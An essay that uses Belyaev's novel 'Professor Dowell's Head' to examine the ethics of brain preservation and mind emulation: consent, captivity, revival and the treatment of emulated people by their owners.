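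Kern benefits from having put Laurent in the asylum even after her rescue. When she takes the platform at the scientific society and accuses him, he tells the ushers that she is having a fit of madness. The police search his house, find nothing, and accept his explanation. Kern cannot silence her by turning a tap, as he can Dowell, but for a while nobody in authority believes her.

### What the heads miss

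Dowell still has his intellect, but he mocks the idea that it is enough. He quotes Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" with a bitter smile, then repeats only that he exists. When he later asks Laurent to let him die, he asks whether he is even a person, and she quotes Descartes back at him. This is a poor answer because he has never doubted that he exists; his complaint is about what existing is now like.

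All Dowell can do for himself is lick his dry lips. Mondry, in the study of Belyaev's surgical fiction, describes the apparatus as sustaining thought while cutting it off from the senses and from the power to act. That is accurate about action but needs qualifying about the senses. Dowell still has them, but he misses the way sensations used to come together. Hay smells good in a field, he says, with the woods nearby and birds singing, and rose cologne is no substitute for a rose. He looks forward to Laurent washing him with a sponge, because touch is his only contact with solid things.

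Belyaev's narrator claims, condescendingly, that Thomas and Brike have it worse because they are simple people for whom life without a body has no point, while Dowell has his science. Dowell's own complaints undercut this, but Thomas and Brike do lose different things than he does. Thomas misses lifting sacks, eating a lot and sleeping soundly. Kern provides films to keep their spirits up, and Thomas laughs at Chaplin until a farm appears on the wall with a young woman milking a cow. He had come to the city to earn enough to buy land and marry a girl at home. Brike cries over dance music. She also dreams of hell and, despite having no heart, feels it freeze with terror.

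Brike and Thomas argue about the soul in the evenings. Brike thinks her soul must be immortal, or it could not have come back. Thomas asks where the soul of her body has gone and decides that people are like machines that run when someone lets in the steam.

Brike asked for a body that men would like, but Gay's body also changes her in ways she did not ask for and does not notice at first. Her wrinkles fade, and she looks twenty instead of thirty. She picks up Gay's elegant turn of the wrist, plays the difficult sliced shot that was Gay's speciality at tennis, and writes in something close to Gay's hand. Her low notes are Gay's contralto, while her high notes are still her own squeak. Arthur points out that this is impossible, because pitch depends on the tension of the whole vocal cord, not on which end is used. The new body also changes what Brike wants, and she loses interest in the cabaret.

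### Captivity and disembodiment

Kern separates the harm he does to Dowell from the hardship of living as a head, to excuse himself. With the electrodes on Dowell's temples, he says he knows Dowell's life is hard but that it isn't his fault. This is false, since Kern chose to wake him. But some of Dowell's suffering would remain even under the kindest keeper. Laurent is gentle and reads and talks with him, yet he still feels phantom gout.

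Other harms in the novel don't depend on the victim being a severed head. Laurent has a whole body but spends much of the book locked up, and Brike finds that Kern won't let her go even after she gets a new body. Kern could immediately stop the theft of Dowell's work, the torture and the disguise without giving Dowell a body. Dowell would then be a severely disabled man with a voice, colleagues and a say in his treatment. He might still want to die, but someone could ask him and act on the answer.

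The two harms also make each other worse. To keep Laurent, Kern needs locked doors, false reports of contentment in her letters, chloroform and an expensive asylum, but he needs only a tap and some cotton wool to keep Dowell. Dowell remembers the beetle as horrifying because he had no hands, but it was also horrifying because he was alone in a room where nobody would hear him.

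## The novel in arguments about preserved and emulated brains

### What Belyaev condemns

Readers disagree about whether Belyaev objects to the science in the novel or only to Kern. The classicist Nadya Williams thinks he objects only to Kern. In *Two Heads Without Bodies, or Don’t Believe the Science*, published in Religion & Liberty Online, she argues that he condemns the murder but has only admiration for the discoveries that keep the heads alive. She also thinks he accepts that progress requires some sacrifices, as one might expect from a writer in a country that praised all science.

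Much of the novel supports her. Kern's operation on Brike succeeds, and the narrator calls its effect on her character perhaps the greatest miracle of all. Dowell never regrets his research, though Belyaev gives him reason to. He tells Laurent, without any sign of remorse, that while he was still Kern's superior, the two of them found that dogs' heads woke in terrible pain and thrashed so hard that the feeding tubes sometimes fell out. Dowell began bathing the cut neck in a fluid, partly named after himself, that numbed and disinfected it. He later woke to a sharp pain in his own neck, and he thinks the fluid saved him from dying a second time.

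Williams goes too far about the sacrifices, though. Kern defends them shortly before he drugs Laurent and has her committed. Laurent objects to both the revival of Dowell's head and the operation on Brike. Belyaev did worry about these questions, even if he raised them through a junior assistant.

The historian Krementsov finds anguished ethical questions in the 1925 story and contrasts them with the Soviet public's fascination with a science that would conquer death. The novel raises such questions too, through Laurent's objections.

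Mondry takes the heads' misery as a sign that Belyaev doubted whether a mind could do without its body. All three heads want bodies, whatever their education, and Dowell is bitter about Descartes. Mondry's further claim that the heads lose their human identity is too strong. Dowell still remembers proposing to his wife by offering to show her a portrait of his fiancée and letting her find a mirror, and he suffers because he is still the same man. Brike is better evidence for Mondry's view, since her new body changes what she wants.

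Mondry also argues that, on the surface, Belyaev blames capitalism, which brings competition and greed into research. Natasha Manolova says much the same in her preface to the Bulgarian edition, though she finds some of his direct attacks on capitalist society naive. Capitalism may explain Kern's thefts and his hurry to exhibit the heads, but not Dowell's phantom gout, which he would also have felt in a Soviet clinic.

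The hero of Belyaev's *The Amphibian Man*, the surgeon Salvator, saves a dying boy by giving him a shark's gills, tells the family that the boy is dead, and brings him up in secret. According to Mondry, Belyaev sees no moral problem in this. Salvator loves the boy and treats the poor for free. Belyaev seems to have objected more to exploitation than to secrecy or lack of consent, so his novels are a poor guide to what a kind keeper should be allowed to do.

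Williams prefers C. S. Lewis's *That Hideous Strength* (1945), in which an organisation called N.I.C.E. keeps the head of an executed murderer alive. Its leaders hope to free minds from bodies and eventually to rule the cosmos. Lewis, a Christian, presents the head as a horror, and Williams reads the project as sacrilege with no redeeming value. She does not know whether Lewis had heard of Belyaev. He cannot have read *Professor Dowell's Head* in English, because the first English translation appeared seventeen years after his death.

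In Sarumuse's *What would you say if someone told you they could kill you* (2018), a blog discussion of mind uploading, a contributor recalls Lewis's head as "a demonic medium". The most useful difference between the two books is that Lewis's head speaks for something else, whereas Dowell describes what being kept alive is like for him, so readers can learn more from Dowell about how a revived person might be wronged.

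### Who cites the novel

Very few people who write about brain preservation or emulation mention Belyaev. Williams does, moving from Dowell's head to Dmitry Itskov, who hoped to let people live forever by exporting their brains to computers. Soviet journalists also recalled the novel when they covered Bryukhonenko's dogs, and Vechnaya Molodost mentions it in an article on head transplants.

People interested in preserving minds tend to cite stories other than Belyaev's. Weinstock (2019), in *Scholar Profile*, reports that the emulation researcher Randal Koene came across the idea at thirteen in Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars*, where a central computer loads stored minds into manufactured bodies. Lightspeed's *Considering Cryonics* opens with Neil R. Jones's "The Jameson Satellite" (1931), about a professor who sends his own body into space in the hope of immortality. Belyaev's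 novel has had no visible influence on the field, so it is useful here as a detailed case for testing other people's arguments.

Williams makes one mistake about the science when she writes that a method for uploading the human brain to the cloud has reportedly worked on rabbits. The rabbit experiment preserved the structure of a brain but uploaded nothing. *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article* explains that the method can preserve the connections between neurons for centuries, and that researchers were only beginning to see how they might map those connections. Williams is right that the procedure is fatal.

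### Brain preservation in 2025 and 2026

Aurelia Song, who developed the rabbit method and co-founded the company Nectome, describes it in the essay *Brain Freeze* (Song and Dever, April 2025). She first pumps a fixative through the brain's vessels, which glues even the proteins in place. Then she slowly adds antifreeze and cools the brain until it sets like glass, without ice crystals. At the temperature of liquid nitrogen, chemical reactions that last one second in a living body would take 48 days. Song checks the result by examining thin slices under an electron microscope. Her rabbit and pig brains won both prizes offered by the Brain Preservation Foundation, which Hayworth co-founded.

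After hundreds of experiments on rats and mice, Song concluded that pumping must start within twelve minutes of death, in an animal that has already received a blood thinner. Her first attempt on a pig, in a converted removal van in 2021, took 22 minutes, and whole sections of the brain received no fluid. She later cut the time to between four and seven minutes and got good images.

For a human patient, this means dying quickly at a planned time with the team already there. The law does not let the team start before death. Song's solution is to work in Oregon, where doctors can prescribe life-ending drugs to terminally ill people with six months or less to live. She is planning a hospice there for people who want preservation.

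Dowell's death would almost have qualified. He suffocated quickly, and Kern, the surgeon beside him, had the equipment and knew how to use it. But Kern's presence is also why Dowell cannot tell whether he was murdered. Any preservation service that waits at the bedside has an interest in the body, so someone without that interest needs to watch the service.

Nobody has revived a complex animal after the full procedure, and Song says that today's technology cannot extract the information in a preserved brain. In June 2026 the newspaper Al Bayan reported that an American company had announced success in preserving the brain's fine structure after death, but that claim does not extend to revival. ChinaTechNews' *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) still treats freezing and uploading as speculative and lists them with head transplants.

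Forecasts in this field have tended to predict progress too soon. Cerullo's *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation* (2016) reported that a large European project aimed to emulate a mouse brain within five years. Nine years later, Song was still building microscopes that she hoped could scan a mouse brain.

### Should people be free to choose it?

Michael Cerullo, in a paper for the Brain Preservation Foundation, thinks patients should be allowed to choose brain preservation. In his view, a person is dead only when the brain structures that hold memory and personality are beyond recovery, even in principle. If preservation keeps those structures intact and emulation can later restore the person, preservation is a life-saving medical procedure. Medical ethics lets patients choose or refuse such procedures, and only serious harm to society could justify taking that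 choice away.

Cerullo then looks for harm of that kind, considering whether only the rich would benefit, whether the world would become too crowded, whether families would press people to sign up, and whether the old would stand in the way of the young. He finds none of these problems serious enough. He adds that if conditions never allow a preserved person to be revived, that person is no worse off than someone who died.

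This leaves out the case of Dowell, who was revived and wished he had stayed dead. Cerullo considers only failures that leave the patient no worse off than death would, but someone deciding on preservation should weigh the chance of a good revival against the chance of one that is worse than death. His conclusion could still hold, because patients may accept grave risks. However, they need to know about those risks, and a right to refuse preservation, which the foundation endorses, does not protect someone who accepts it and is then revived as a captive, as Dowell was in Kern's laboratory.

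Cerullo himself notes that the law, when he wrote, treated frozen people as anatomical donations with no rights, and he expected this to become unacceptable as the evidence for revival grew. Dowell had also given his body for anatomical work. Cerullo suggests that emulations could run in underground computing facilities in unwanted desert, to save space. Dowell's captivity in the novel raises the question of who would be allowed to visit them.

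### Who would want them back?

By 2018, Nectome had taken deposits from 25 customers but had no idea how anyone would revive them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, writing that year, doubted that future people would go to the trouble. He used the example of Ötzi, whose 5,000-year-old body was found in an Alpine glacier in 1991. Brooks thought Italy would gladly have supported Ötzi for life if doctors had been able to revive him, because he could have told historians so much. But if there had been ten thousand people like Ötzi to revive, each would have been less interesting.

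Brooks expects future people to revive the famous, and perhaps their own parents and spouses. The rest would be strangers with no useful skills and no understanding of the culture. He argues that future people's greater wealth might not help these strangers, because people today are far richer than the Elizabethans and still turn refugees away.

Brooks worries about neglect, which has already happened in cryonics. An early Californian organisation relied on relatives to keep paying for refrigeration, and when they stopped, it let all but one of its clients thaw. Kern represents the opposite danger, since he revives people only because he has a use for them. If revival is expensive, the people with the strongest reason to pay for it will include those who expect something in return. Scientific skill would therefore make a person more likely to be revived, but also more likely to be exploited.

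### What carries over to an emulation

A preserved brain is inactive and cannot miss its body or resent its keeper, so Dowell's complaints do not apply to storage itself. Such troubles could begin only with revival, and an emulation could suffer them only if it were conscious. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford philosopher trained in computational neuroscience, considers conscious emulations plausible if emulation is possible at all, according to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. His *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. Applying the same approach to emulated people would give Dowell's testimony some weight.

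An emulation would depend on its keeper even more than Dowell does. Kern controls Dowell's blood and air but can change Dowell's mind only by persuading or hurting him, whereas the owner of an emulation could edit it directly. A Gizmodo article on Sandberg's work also lists illegal copying, instant erasure and a lack of privacy among the dangers, and notes that people may dispute who owns a brain scan.

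Whoever runs an emulation would also control its speech, as Kern controls Dowell's, because it could talk only through channels that somebody else provides. Speed could isolate it further. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience a visitor's one-minute pause as nearly seventeen hours. Gizmodo asks whether emulations should have a right to live in real time, so that they can deal with the rest of society.

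That speed would also be part of their value. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), which asks whom to emulate first, imagines many copies of one brain working on the same problem, much faster than the original and with perfect recall. It also mentions keeping an emulation's power in check by giving it goals that the original person shared. Kern exploits such a goal when he makes mistakes that Dowell cannot bear to leave uncorrected. Shared goals make an emulation easier to direct, but they do not show that it is free to stop. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), which deals with conscious AI in general, counts forced work without pay or rest among the wrongs people might do to it.

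A commercial owner would also have a reason to hide distress. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company, OpenMind, that develops an emulation named Emma. OpenMind could monitor her for states that indicate pain in humans, but during training she would often be in states that no human brain has been in, and neuroscience might not be able to interpret them. The company could disable her capacity for pain, but that would probably impair her. Bradley and Saad also point out that the company's incentive is to prevent the appearance of suffering rather than the suffering itself. Kern has the same incentive when he sends Laurent's mother reassuring letters.

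Ending its existence could be easier or harder for an emulation than for Dowell. An owner could give it a painless way to stop, which Dowell never has, but stopping one copy would not stop the others, and the owner could restart the stopped copy from a backup. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, Sandberg argues that if we may not pull the plug on a human patient, we may not switch off that patient's emulation either, even if it is incurably ill and expensive to run. Such a rule would protect emulations that want to live, but it would also trap any that want to stop unless it respected their requests.

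The novel has no equivalent of copying. *Replication Ethics* (2017) asks how much moral weight several emulations of one brain should have, assuming they are all conscious and all preserve the original person's identity. Even on that assumption, one copy's consent would not obviously bind another. A copy that has worked for a year has different memories from one that woke this morning, and might want different things.

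A virtual body could spare an emulation much of what Dowell endures. A good enough simulation could give him back the hay, the woods and the birds all at once. But the emulation's owner would choose the body, and an owner who could adjust its simulated hormones could deliberately change the emulation's tastes without it noticing, as Brike's new body changes hers.

### A chemist and her later owner

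Suppose a terminally ill chemist asks a charity to preserve her brain and revive her when it can. Decades later the charity fails, and a drug company buys its brain scans. The company runs an emulation of her, gives it a comfortable virtual body, and has it work as a researcher in a virtual laboratory. Assume the emulation is conscious and is the same person as the chemist.

| What Kern does to Dowell | Does it happen to the chemist? |
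|---|---|
| Revives him without permission | No, she asked for revival, though not by this company or as its employee |
| Hides him from his son | Yes, if the company keeps her existence secret |
| Decides when he may speak | Yes, and it could also alter her messages |
| Publishes his work as his own | Yes, if it takes the credit for her results |
| Tortures him for refusing to work | Not necessarily, because it can reset her |
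| Keeps him alive against his will | Yes, unless she can stop every copy |
| Plans to destroy him when the work is done | Yes, if it deletes her once she is no longer useful |

Her consent is much stronger than Dowell's because she wanted to wake up, but it still doesn't cover the work. She agreed to an arrangement with a charity that had promised to help her, and was then sold to an owner with other plans. If the law treats her scan as a donated specimen, the company may not need her consent.

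The chemist might enjoy the job at first, as Dowell enjoys planning Brike's operation, but that doesn't show how the company would treat her if she wanted to leave. Kern had only one Dowell, who still remembered being tortured and isolated when the bungled experiments drew him back to work. The company could try each of these methods on a fresh copy of the chemist, delete the copies that refused, and keep the one that gave in. That copy would remember only that a colleague had made a mistake and she had wanted to fix it. If an inspector asked whether anyone had ever forced her to work, she would sincerely say no.
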